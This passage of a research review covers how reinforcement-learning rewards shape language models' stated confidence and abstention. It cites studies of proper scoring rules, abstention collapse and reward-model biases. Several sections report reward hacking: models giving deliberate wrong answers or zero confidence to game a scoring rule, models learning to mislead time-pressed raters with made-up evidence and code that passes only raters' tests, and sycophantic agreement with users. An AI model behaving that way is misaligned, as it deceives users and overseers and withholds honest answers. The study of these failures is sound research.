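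Damani and colleagues tested their warning about the logarithmic score with a guessing game. The model received up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong, and report zero confidence. The version trained with the logarithmic score did this almost every time and had an accuracy of zero, while the RLCR version was right 34.4% of the time. On HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy and showed no sign of favoring wrong answers.

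Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, found such behaviour on ordinary question sets and named it confidence reward hacking. They also worked out which rewards rule it out in theory. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer at confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. A scheme gives no advantage to deliberate errors or dishonest confidence if it meets three conditions:

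1. At every q, the slopes of the two functions satisfy q · f′(q) + (1 − q) · g′(q) = 0, so a small step away from honest confidence gains nothing.
2. As confidence rises, f never falls and g never rises.
3. As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make Savage's curve bend upwards, and the third prevents it from sloping down at the start. A curve that meets all three never falls, so a better chance of being right never reduces the expected reward. RLCR meets the third condition because right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. A doubled Brier penalty fails it because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0. The logarithmic score also fails it because the reward for a right answer falls without limit as confidence approaches zero.

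Plain right-or-wrong grading passes all three conditions, but only in a weak sense. It gives the model no reason to answer wrongly on purpose, but also no reason to report its confidence honestly, because the score doesn't depend on the confidence it states.

These schemes are closely related to the error penalties that Kalai and colleagues proposed, since each penalty λ makes answering worthwhile only when confidence exceeds a threshold, t = λ/(1 + λ). Imagine scoring one answer under every threshold between 0 and 1. A stated confidence of 60% can then mean answering wherever the threshold is below 60% and abstaining elsewhere. Tan and colleagues prove that adding up the points across thresholds, with any suitable weights, gives a reward that meets the three conditions. Weighting each threshold by 2(1 − t) gives exactly the RLCR reward. A stated confidence thus serves users with different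 tolerances for error, whereas a model that only learns when to abstain must use a single threshold.

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct under different rewards to see whether models would exploit a faulty scheme. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing.

| Reward | Easy questions | Medium questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
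| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness − 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With a doubled Brier penalty, the model lost about 16% of the right answers it gave under correctness-only training on easy questions, and 54% on hard ones. This fits the theory, because a deliberate error earns a higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 50%. Under the logarithmic scheme, that threshold is about 65%, and the losses were larger at every difficulty level. Some of the gamed responses were "Unknown" with zero confidence. Many users would prefer that to a bluff, but it also withholds guesses that would have been right and useful when labelled "30%". Tan and colleagues warn that developers could miss the problem, since a model can give up on some questions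 while its overall accuracy rises.

The theory shows when gaming a scoring rule increases reward, but not whether a model will learn to do it in training. On DeepMath-103K, a set of mathematics problems, both faulty schemes drove accuracy to almost zero at every level of difficulty. On BigMath, another set, the doubled Brier penalty barely reduced accuracy, even on hard problems that the model solved only about a third of the time. The researchers leave this difference for future work to explain. It may depend partly on whether the model happens to try gaming the rule early in training.

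Keeping confidence away from zero can also make a faulty scheme safe. Tan and colleagues reduced the weight of the logarithmic score to about 0.19 and let the model state confidence only in whole percentages, counting the lowest as about 0.5%. With both changes, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training.

### Choosing which way to err

Expected reward is highest at q = p under every strictly proper rule, but the rules differ in how heavily they penalize overconfidence and underconfidence. Tan and colleagues order a family of schemes from those that tolerate overconfidence to those that tolerate underconfidence. For four of these schemes, the table shows how much expected reward a model loses on the birth dates if it states 50% or 10% when its true chance is 30%.

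| Scheme | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| "Overconfidence-4" | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| Correctness − Brier (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| "Brier-log hybrid" | 0.036 | 0.024 |

The hybrid gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It resembles the Brier rule at low confidence, but its penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as confidence approaches 100%. Claiming 90% confidence on the birth dates would score −0.71 on average, compared with −0.27 under RLCR. The hybrid might suit a medical system, where false certainty is especially dangerous.

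The choice among the three strictly proper schemes would make no difference to a perfectly calibrated model, which would report 30% under any of them. Real models have limited capacity and training, so the shape of the penalty affects which errors remain. Across three small models, Tan and colleagues generally found less overconfidence as they moved towards the cautious end of the range. The exception was one model on DeepMath-103K, a result they attribute to many badly formatted answers.

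A scoring rule that doesn't reward deliberate errors can still produce a less accurate model than correctness-only training does. On the easy DeepMath problems, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct reached 53% accuracy with correctness-only training but only 33% with the hybrid, which meets all three conditions.

### Training the confidence separately

Training also doesn't encourage deliberate errors if the reward never affects the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) had the model answer first, then treated the answer as fixed and trained only the confidence it reported afterwards. This let them use the logarithmic score without adding a point for correctness. They describe this as a betting game in which the model bets more on answers it is more confident in.

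Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, to state its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023, while its accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Before training, the model mostly gave scores of 8 or more; afterwards it used much more of the scale.

The improvement carried over to some new subjects but not all. On multiple-choice medical questions, the calibration error fell from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions it barely rose, from 0.282 to 0.293, although the model became better at giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

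Damani and colleagues tried the same separation on their RLVR model, using the Brier penalty. The model's accuracy stayed at 62.0%, and its calibration error on HotpotQA fell to 0.08, much lower than with RLVR alone but higher than with RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answers may reinforce each other. Separate training is still attractive for a model whose answers are already good, because the developer has less to balance.

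Honest confidence can also guide what a system does next. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the same group as *Rewarding Doubt*, describes a diagnostic system for four abdominal diseases. One part of the system proposes a diagnosis and states its confidence. Another part uses this to decide whether to order another test or commit to a diagnosis. If the stated confidence were always 95%, the system could not use it to judge when more tests were worthwhile.

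### Rewarding several answers at once

A single answer with 30% confidence doesn't show how the other 70% is distributed. A genealogist looking for a date would like to know whether most of it falls on a second date or is spread across many. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to give three different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty across the three.

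On a medical data set where several diagnoses can fit the same symptoms, training a model to list several diagnoses raised the researchers' measure of how many valid diagnoses each set contained to 0.77, from 0.65 when three separate answers were drawn from a model trained by ordinary RLCR. It also used fewer than half as many tokens. But the first diagnosis in the list was right only 43% of the time, against 55% for the model trained to give one answer. A doctor drawing up a list of possibilities to test might accept a less accurate first diagnosis, but someone who reads only that diagnosis would be worse off.

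### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume the grader is always right. If the answer key contains baptism dates instead of birth dates, RLCR rewards a model for giving the baptism date with high confidence, and a perfectly calibrated model will state its chance of matching the key, not of being right. Even a small fault in the checking has this effect. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted a TriviaQA answer as correct if its words overlapped enough with the reference answer. Their rule would accept "3 July 1810" as the birth date of someone born on 15 July 1810, because two of the three words match. The model would learn to be confident about dates it often gets slightly wrong. The proofs also assume that stating an answer doesn't change the outcome, which is true for birth dates but not for every forecast.

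They also assume that the learner finds the best policy the reward allows. Puri and colleagues found a case where it didn't. In their version of HotpotQA, each question had one right answer, and the model's three suggestions included it less than 30% of the time, so the three confidences should usually have added up to much less than 100%. The model kept the total at about 100%, a pattern apparently carried over from before the training. Its calibration error on its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for the model trained to give just one answer. Lower totals would have earned a higher reward, but the model didn't explore them enough to learn this.

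## Penalties for wrong answers and credit for "I don't know"

A model that is unsure can decline to answer instead of stating its confidence. Developers can train it to do so with a ternary reward, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, gives 0 for "I don't know" and deducts λ points for a wrong answer.

### From a penalty to a threshold

If an answer has a chance p of being correct, giving it earns on average

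p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ

Abstaining earns 0, so answering is better when

p > λ/(1 + λ)

The right-hand side is the answer threshold, t. Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow's 1970 paper on when a recognition system should leave an input unclassified.

The table applies the rule to models B and C from earlier. Both get 30 of 100 birth dates right, but B has a 30% chance of being right on each date, while C has a 90% chance on 20 dates and a 15% chance on the other 80.

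| Penalty | Threshold | Score for answering everything | Best score for model B | Best score for model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 30 | 30, by answering everything | 30, by answering everything |
| 1 | 50% | −40 | 0, by abstaining on everything | 16, by answering 20 |
| 9 | 90% | −600 | 0, by abstaining on everything | 0, whether or not it answers the 20 |

Model C does better at λ = 1 because it can distinguish its good guesses from its bad ones. Without that ability, Model B does best under a penalty by always answering "I don't know."

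Developers can set the same thresholds by giving credit for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and the model's answer has probability p of being correct. If a wrong answer earns 0 and "I don't know" earns k, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p is above k. If a wrong answer loses 1 point and "I don't know" earns r, the threshold is (1 + r)/2.

### Training with a fixed penalty

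In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained two small open models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B when it could also read retrieved documents.

| Training | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

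The penalty halved the errors compared with right-or-wrong training, but it also lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. The model abstained mostly where it should, including on 84.5% of a set of hard questions that almost no version could answer.

The researchers also tried giving "I don't know" −0.5 or +0.5 points instead of 0, which moves the threshold from 50% to 25% or 75%. As the threshold rose from 25% to 50% to 75%, the error rate fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. Wei and colleagues concluded that 0 was the best reward for abstaining because that model had the highest accuracy minus error rate. But this measure gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0 for abstaining, so it favoured the model trained with those same scores. With a penalty of 3 points per error, the model trained with +0.5 for abstaining would have scored highest.

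In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested larger penalties with a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. For each penalty, they trained a separate copy of Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics problems.

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% |
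| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% |

A penalty of 1 removed almost half of the errors and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 removed 2.4 points of errors but also 19 points of right answers.

The copies can also work in sequence. If the most cautious copy gets each question first and passes it to the next whenever it abstains, the system gets 90.0% right with an average of 1.58 attempts per question. That is close to the 91.1% from a vote among 16 answers by the λ = 0 copy. However, the last copy in line answers almost everything it receives, which brings the error rate back up to 10%.

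On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, responded less smoothly to the penalty. A penalty of 1 cut its errors from about 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 10, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but on only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up abstaining on everything. The format rules may have contributed to this, because an answer that ran too long lost half the penalty, or 10 points. At the start of training, the model exceeded the length limit on about 90% of the hard puzzles.

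Even a penalty of 1 can cause this failure, which *KARL* calls the "abstention trap". Before training, Llama 3.1 8B answered 38.7% of a set of real search queries correctly and Qwen2.5-7B answered 23.0%, both below the 50% threshold. Many groups of sampled answers contained wrong answers and "I don't know" but no correct answers. In such a group, the update always makes abstaining more likely. With small batches of 64, abstention rose to 100%. Every answer in every group then earned the same reward, so the model could learn nothing more.

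The remedy in *KARL* uses each group of sampled answers to estimate whether the model can answer the question. Right answers earn 1 and errors lose 1. Abstaining earns 1 if no answer in the group is right, and loses 1 otherwise. Training begins with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards on half the questions, so that the model doesn't stop answering before it has learned to recall what it knows. When all the questions had right-or-wrong rewards at this stage, the model stopped abstaining, and the later stage couldn't reverse this because there were no abstentions to reward.

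| Model and reward | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ternary | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Llama, KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |
| Qwen, ternary | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% | 6.8 |
| Qwen, KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% | 2.1 |

KARL produces more right answers, but for Qwen it also allows so many more errors that the score at λ = 1 falls. This happens because abstaining earns no more reward than a wrong answer when the group of answers to a question includes a right one. If a model's answers to a question are right one time in ten, a group of eight will include a right one 57% of the time.

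### Stating the threshold in the prompt

A model trained with one penalty has one level of caution, which won't suit every user. Ordinary models often change their behavior little when told the penalty for an error. Mohamadi and colleagues asked 11 leading models of 2024 and 2025 to answer 1,273 medical questions, with penalties of up to 100 points for an error. None of the models ever chose "I don't know". On harder science questions, some models did abstain more when the penalty was higher, and GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% with a penalty of 100.

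A developer could instead vary the threshold during training and state it in each prompt. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with Qwen3-4B on mathematics problems, drawing thresholds at random between 0 and 1. The model refused about equally often whatever threshold the prompt gave. It refused too often even at a threshold of 0, where a wrong guess carries no penalty.

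In a similar experiment by Mohamadi and colleagues, a single model's abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between stated penalties of 0 and 10, compared with 34 points for separately trained copies. The single model behaved much like one trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the penalties it had seen.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure partly to the arithmetic of the group-relative update. If ten answers to a question include three wrong dates and seven abstentions, a penalty of 1 gives each wrong date an advantage of −1.53 and each abstention +0.65. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are nine times as far apart, but the update divides by a standard deviation that is also nine times as large, so the advantages stay the same even though the prompt states a different penalty.

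The size of the penalty affects the advantages only in groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and these groups were rare. Without the division, a wrong date would have an advantage of −0.7 under the smaller penalty and −6.3 under the larger one.

Removing the division creates a different problem, because the penalty λ = t/(1 − t) grows without limit as the threshold t approaches 100%. A few questions with high thresholds can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b, where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. By the end, a right answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. At a 90% threshold, a right answer earns 0.1 instead of 1, and a wrong one loses 0.9 instead of 9. The ratio of penalty to reward is the same, so the threshold doesn't change.

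The researchers used this method, which they call RLEC, to train Qwen3-4B on 30,000 mathematics and general-knowledge questions. Across eight tests, raising the threshold stated in the prompt from 10% to 90% raised the model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. When the researchers put the division back, the abstention rates for different thresholds became nearly the same again.

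The division can't be the whole explanation, though. Mohamadi and colleagues had already left it out, and their model still responded only weakly.

RLEC also worked much better for mathematics than for obscure facts. On a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with RLEC missed its stated accuracy targets by 37 percentage points on average. Its average score was −0.13, so it would have scored higher by always abstaining. The model had learned to adjust how often it abstained to suit the prompt, but its confidence in its answers was still much too high.

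### How a sensible penalty can silence a model

The threshold rule describes what a model should do if it knows p and chooses the option with the highest expected score. Training instead changes a model in small steps. *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that these steps can lead the model to refuse every question, including ones it would almost always get right.

Let a be the probability that the model answers a question, and let v be the log-odds of answering, ln(a/(1 − a)). The reward changes v at a rate proportional to

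a(1 − a) × [(1 + λ)p − λ]

The expression in square brackets is the average gain from answering, which is positive when p is above the threshold and negative when p is below it. The factor a(1 − a) is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but only about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time. A model that rarely answers gets little feedback on what its answers would have earned.

If every question had its own v, this would only slow training, and with a weak enough anchor to the original model, each question would still end up on the correct side of the threshold. But a language model uses the same weights for all questions. Suppose λ is 4.5, which puts the threshold at 82%, and model C is training on its 100 birth dates.

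1. Answering the 20 dates it knows well would earn 9 points in total. Answering the other 80 would lose 294.
2. The best policy is to answer only the 20. To find it, the model has to learn to tell the two groups apart.
3. A quicker improvement is to answer less often on all 100. The 80 poor questions push towards this about 33 times as hard as the 20 good ones push against it.
4. As the model becomes quieter, a(1 − a) shrinks for the good questions too, so the push to answer them fades before it can have much effect.
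5. The total score rises from −285 towards 0. A developer watching the score sees a steady improvement, and may not notice that the model is on its way to answering nothing.

One might expect the anchor, the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model, to stop the collapse. But the anchor's pull on v is

−β × a(1 − a) × (v − v₀)

where β is the anchor's strength and v₀ is the original log-odds. This contains the same factor a(1 − a), so the anchor loses its grip just as the model stops answering.

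The total penalty for drifting is also limited. If the original model answered 88% of questions, refusing everything adds ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1, to the measure of drift. β is typically between 0.001 and 0.05, so the anchor deducts at most about 0.1 points per question, compared with the roughly 2.5 points per question lost in the example by answering 88% of the time.

The standard anchor uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is asymmetric. It heavily penalizes a model for starting to do things the original almost never did, but only lightly for no longer doing things the original did often. Che and colleagues show that the reverse version would prevent the model from giving up answering altogether, because the penalty grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

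The collapse depends on three conditions:

- Answering every question would lose points on average.
- The model decides through a shared measure of confidence that has a limited range, so a change for one question affects the others.
- Abstaining is one of the actions the model tries during training.

In the kind of model the proof covers, removing any one of these prevents the collapse. The silence isn't always permanent, but escaping it can take an extremely long time.

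### When the learned threshold moves to one half

Dividing by the group's standard deviation adds another distortion once answers have become rare. Suppose a group contains nine abstentions and one answer, and λ is 4.5. If the answer is right, its advantage is +3.0. If it is wrong, its advantage is −3.0, because the division cancels the size of the penalty. The average push towards answering is therefore

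3p − 3(1 − p) = 3(2p − 1)

This is positive whenever p is above 50%. With larger groups, the 3 becomes a bigger number, but the threshold stays at 50% whatever penalty the developer chose.

At λ = 4.5, the model should answer only when its chance p of being right is above 82%, but the update also encourages answering when p is between 50% and 82%. An answer with a 60% chance of being right loses 1.2 points on average, yet training makes such answers more common. Once several of them appear in the same group, the full penalty has more effect and training makes them less common. The model ends up answering at a rate that depends on the group size, roughly one try in ten for groups of ten.

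### The collapse in real models

Che and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen2.5-1.5B, mixing trivia questions that the model could mostly answer with questions that it mostly couldn't. The first token of each response had to signal either an answer or a refusal, so the researchers could measure the model's exact probability of answering. Their update didn't divide by the standard deviation, which rules out that distortion as the cause of the result.

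On 500 held-out questions that the model knew well, its median probability of answering fell from essentially 100% to below 1% within ten training steps in all three runs. By step 8,000 it was at most 0.002%. When the researchers forced the model to respond, it was still right 94–97% of the time, so it hadn't forgotten the answers.

A control experiment removed the reward signal from the hard questions and left everything else the same. The model kept answering the easy ones. This is good evidence that the penalties on hard questions had made it stop answering easy ones.

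In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and hardly answered anything for about 6,000 steps. It then recovered, but only on some questions. The median probability of answering returned to 100%, while the average reached just 65%.

These results seem to conflict with the successes of fixed penalties. Che and colleagues point out that TruthRL used λ = 1, for which 50% is the correct threshold, so the distortion from the division does no harm. They also suggest that its training questions may have been easy enough that a model could answer all of them without losing points overall. They note that where answering everything does lose points, a collapsing model would also produce a rising average reward.

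The second of these explanations fits some of the results. With retrieved documents, the untrained Llama model got more CRAG questions right than wrong. The mathematics experiments fit too, since a model as accurate as the λ = 0 copy could answer every question at a penalty of 5 and still gain points on average. But without documents, Qwen2.5-7B got 30.6% of the CRAG questions right and 48.1% wrong. After ternary training, it still answered about a third of the questions, and nearly three quarters of those answers were right. So answering everything can lose points on average without causing a complete collapse.

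One possible reason is that ordinary models may separate easy and hard questions faster than the simplified model in the proof. Another is that the model in Reinforced Hesitation reasons at length before it decides to abstain, while Che and colleagues tested only refusals signalled by the first token. A third is that their theorem doesn't cover a standard language model, in which answers and refusals share all the same weights, although they tested such a model and it did collapse.

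### Incentives to choose and incentives to learn

A large penalty can also do harm when the system never abstains. Missing a case of pneumonia is usually much worse than raising a false alarm, so developers often give missed cases extra weight in the training loss, the number that training is designed to reduce. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) examined this practice with chest X-rays, counting a missed case as 99 times as bad as a false alarm. By that same measure, the model trained with the extra weight made worse predictions than one trained without it and adjusted afterwards.

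At first sight the two approaches should be equivalent. If a missed case costs 99 and a false alarm costs 1, a doctor should act whenever the chance of pneumonia is above 1%. Suppose the developer builds these weights into the logarithmic score. The best prediction for a patient whose true chance is p is then

99p/(98p + 1)

The weighting turns a true chance of 1% into a prediction of 50%, 10% into 92% and 20% into 96%. Anyone who knows the formula can convert the predictions back, so the weighting would lose no information if the model had learned the same things from the X-rays.

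Autor and colleagues argue that a 99-to-1 weighting changes what a classifier learns. A classifier has to learn which features of an image indicate disease and also choose a prediction based on what it has learned. The weighting gives it the right incentive to choose but can weaken its incentive to learn.

For example, suppose a group of patients has a 10% chance of pneumonia, and a faint shadow would divide them into two equal groups with chances of 5% and 15%. Learning to see the shadow reduces both the weighted and the unweighted loss, but if the two sets of weights have the same total, the weighted loss falls only about a fifth as much. The weighting therefore weakens the incentive to learn about the shadow, even though doing so might be a step towards finding patients whose risk is really below 1%. Among patients whose chance is already below 1%, the weighting strengthens the incentive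 to learn. Whether the weighting helps overall depends on the patients and on what there is to learn.

The same distinction applies to questions about birth dates. With a penalty of 9, a model whose best guess is right 30% of the time should abstain and earn 0. If it learns enough to be right 60% of the time, it should still abstain, and its expected reward doesn't rise until its accuracy passes 90%. Under RLCR, improving from 30% to 60% raises the expected reward from 0.09 to 0.36.

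### Training honest probabilities and applying the stakes later

As a remedy, Autor and colleagues propose training the model without the stakes and adjusting its predictions afterwards. Che and colleagues recommend a similar method for language models. In training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence, and the system applies the threshold only when someone uses the model. Since the model never abstains in training, it can't learn to abstain on everything.

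Their reward resembles RLCR but gives correctness more weight than the Brier penalty. With equal weights, a model that is always wrong and reports zero confidence has no immediate incentive to improve, because the expected reward is p², where p is the probability of a correct answer, and p² is flat at p = 0. In their experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this training raised the share of answers that cleared the threshold from 47% to about 80%, while accuracy and calibration also improved. However, they used a separately trained predictor to read the model's confidence from its internal activity, and didn't test whether the model could state its confidence in words.

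After their attempt to put thresholds in the prompt failed, Wu and colleagues trained a model to write its confidence. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the calibration error was 0.56 after ordinary right-or-wrong training and 0.18 after confidence training. Accuracy was also slightly higher after confidence training, at 39.5% compared with 36.1%. Although the model had trained only on mathematics, the improvement partly carried over to SimpleQA, where calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. That is still very large for a model that answered about 6% of the questions correctly.

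Direct comparisons are less favourable to applying the penalty after training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model with RLCR, discarded any answer whose stated confidence was below the threshold, and compared the results with those of copies they trained for each penalty. RLCR was slightly better when errors were free, but it scored 1.5 points lower per 100 questions at a penalty of 1, about 4 points lower at penalties of 2 and 5, and 18.6 points lower at a penalty of 10. At a penalty of 10, both methods made errors on just under 3% of questions, but RLCR answered 42.7% of questions correctly, compared with 62.9% for the copy trained for that penalty.

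Rounding may explain much of the largest gap. He et al. found that their RLCR model stated its confidence only in tenths, such as 0.8 or 0.9. A penalty of 10 sets the threshold at 0.91, so a model like that would withhold every answer it had marked 0.9. The model in the comparison also seems to have used few distinct values, since raising the threshold from 0.67 to 0.83 changed its results by at most 0.1 percentage points. A finer scale, or a correction fitted to past results, might recover many of the withheld answers, but neither team tested this.

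He et al. compared RLEC with thresholded RLCR and found that the result depended on model size. With 4 billion parameters, RLCR had the better average score, but RLEC missed its accuracy targets by less. With 30 billion, RLEC was better on both measures. The highest threshold they used was 0.9, so a stated confidence of 0.9 was always enough to meet the threshold.

Mohamadi and colleagues acknowledge that thresholding would work just as well if the candidate answers were the same and the stated confidence were perfectly calibrated. But they argue that in real models the stakes can also affect how the model looks for an answer. When errors are heavily penalized, it may be worth checking a calculation again or trying another method. A model that is told the stakes only after it has finished can't adjust its effort in this way.

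Training a model to give honest probabilities therefore makes most sense when users face different stakes, which a fixed penalty can't adjust to, or when the model can't answer most of the questions, since a penalty might then teach it to always say "I don't know". When the stakes are known in advance and the model is usually right, training directly with the penalty can work better. For obscure birth dates, there is a good case for stating a probability, because the model doesn't know most of them and people want them for different reasons. One genealogist might treat a date marked "30%" as a lead to check in the parish register, while another might leave the entry blank.

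## When human approval stands in for accuracy

An error penalty works only if the grader notices the error. A grader with a correct answer key will catch every wrong birth date, but a person reading a fluent paragraph about a minor engraver usually can't tell whether the date in it is correct. In RLHF, the reward comes from that person's judgement at the moment of reading, so the reward model learns the person's mistakes too.

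Suppose a rater gives 1 point for a date that looks right, deducts 1 for a date that looks wrong, and gives 0 for "I don't know". The rater approves every right date and some wrong ones. The table shows the average reward on the batch of birth dates, where the model's best guess is right three times in ten.

| Wrong dates the rater misses | Right date | Wrong date, on average | Best guess on every question | "I don't know" |
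|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | −0.50 | −0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 75% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0 |

Once the rater misses more than about 29% of the wrong dates, bluffing earns more than honesty, although the penalty is the same throughout. The answer threshold is still 50%, but it now applies to the chance that the rater approves. If the rater misses a share m of the wrong dates, that chance is

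p + (1 − p)m

A model can therefore earn more by learning more dates, which raises p, or by making its wrong dates more convincing, which raises m.

### An experiment with raters in a hurry

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training raises m in practice. They used two tasks and models with about seven billion parameters, which are small by current standards. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

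For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on judgments from people who evaluated similar arguments without a time limit, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests in the test suite. This imitated the raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

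| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the raters' errors, since they earned $3 for a correct verdict on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

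Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a rater wrote. After training, wrong programs could pass all of a rater's tests, and one passed four of them but only 27% of the full test suite. The code was also harder to read, so raters depended more on their tests. In the reading task, both versions of the model made up evidence, but the trained version's made-up evidence was more convincing and its arguments had fewer contradictions.

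Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and the share of their wrong outputs that raters approved rose much less. This comparison is the best evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

The effect on birth dates could be large. Suppose raters at first miss 41% of the wrong dates, and training the model raises this to 65%, as it did in the first reading experiment. If the model's accuracy stayed at 30%, its approval rate would rise from 59% to 76%. It would have to raise its accuracy to about 59% to gain as much approval without becoming more persuasive. Since birthdays follow no pattern, persuasion may well be easier to learn.

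### Graders that mark down doubt

Much of the later evidence concerns the graders. *Search Arena* (2025) collected users' choices between AI systems that search the web. In a statistical model of those choices, citations irrelevant to the claims they accompanied helped an answer almost as much as citations that supported the claims (weights of 0.27 and 0.29). This fits Naboulsi's suggestion that fake citations may be a form of reward hacking.

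Other raters are harder to fool. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for questions about scientific literature, clearly preferred relevant and correctly attributed citations. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges marked answers down when in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Readers can spot such a mismatch on the page, but they have to open a source to check whether it supports a claim. So m depends on who is rating and how much work checking takes.

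Graders also respond to how certain an answer sounds. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The human raters behind such models also disliked hedging but did not particularly favour emphasis, so a model would score highest by leaving out its doubts. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) attached different confidence scores to identical answers. Reward models consistently favoured higher confidence, whether raters had originally chosen or rejected the answer. Under such a grader, a model with a 30% chance of being right would score better by claiming 90%.

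The bias persists in newer reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five of them, including the top scorer on a standard benchmark. A grader that knows the answer should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one last. All five models scored wrong answers higher when they were stated plainly than when they began with "I'm not entirely sure". When only the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%.

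This bias is fairly easy to reduce. A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists separately for hedged and plain answers, took the difference between the two averages as the direction of hedging, and removed the component in that direction from each list before the model computed a score. The corrected models scored hedged answers higher on questions they would otherwise have got wrong, and plain answers higher on the rest. Their average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

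Attempts to correct a reward model's bias can also go too far. Older reward models tended to favour long answers. Developers tried to remove that preference from some newer models, which then penalised long answers so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Fein and colleagues measured it in the same five reward models, using only questions that each could grade correctly when the user gave no opinion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured agreeing with it 24% to 63% of the time. The method that worked for hedging failed here, because removing the preference for agreement also made the reward models less likely to agree with users who were right.

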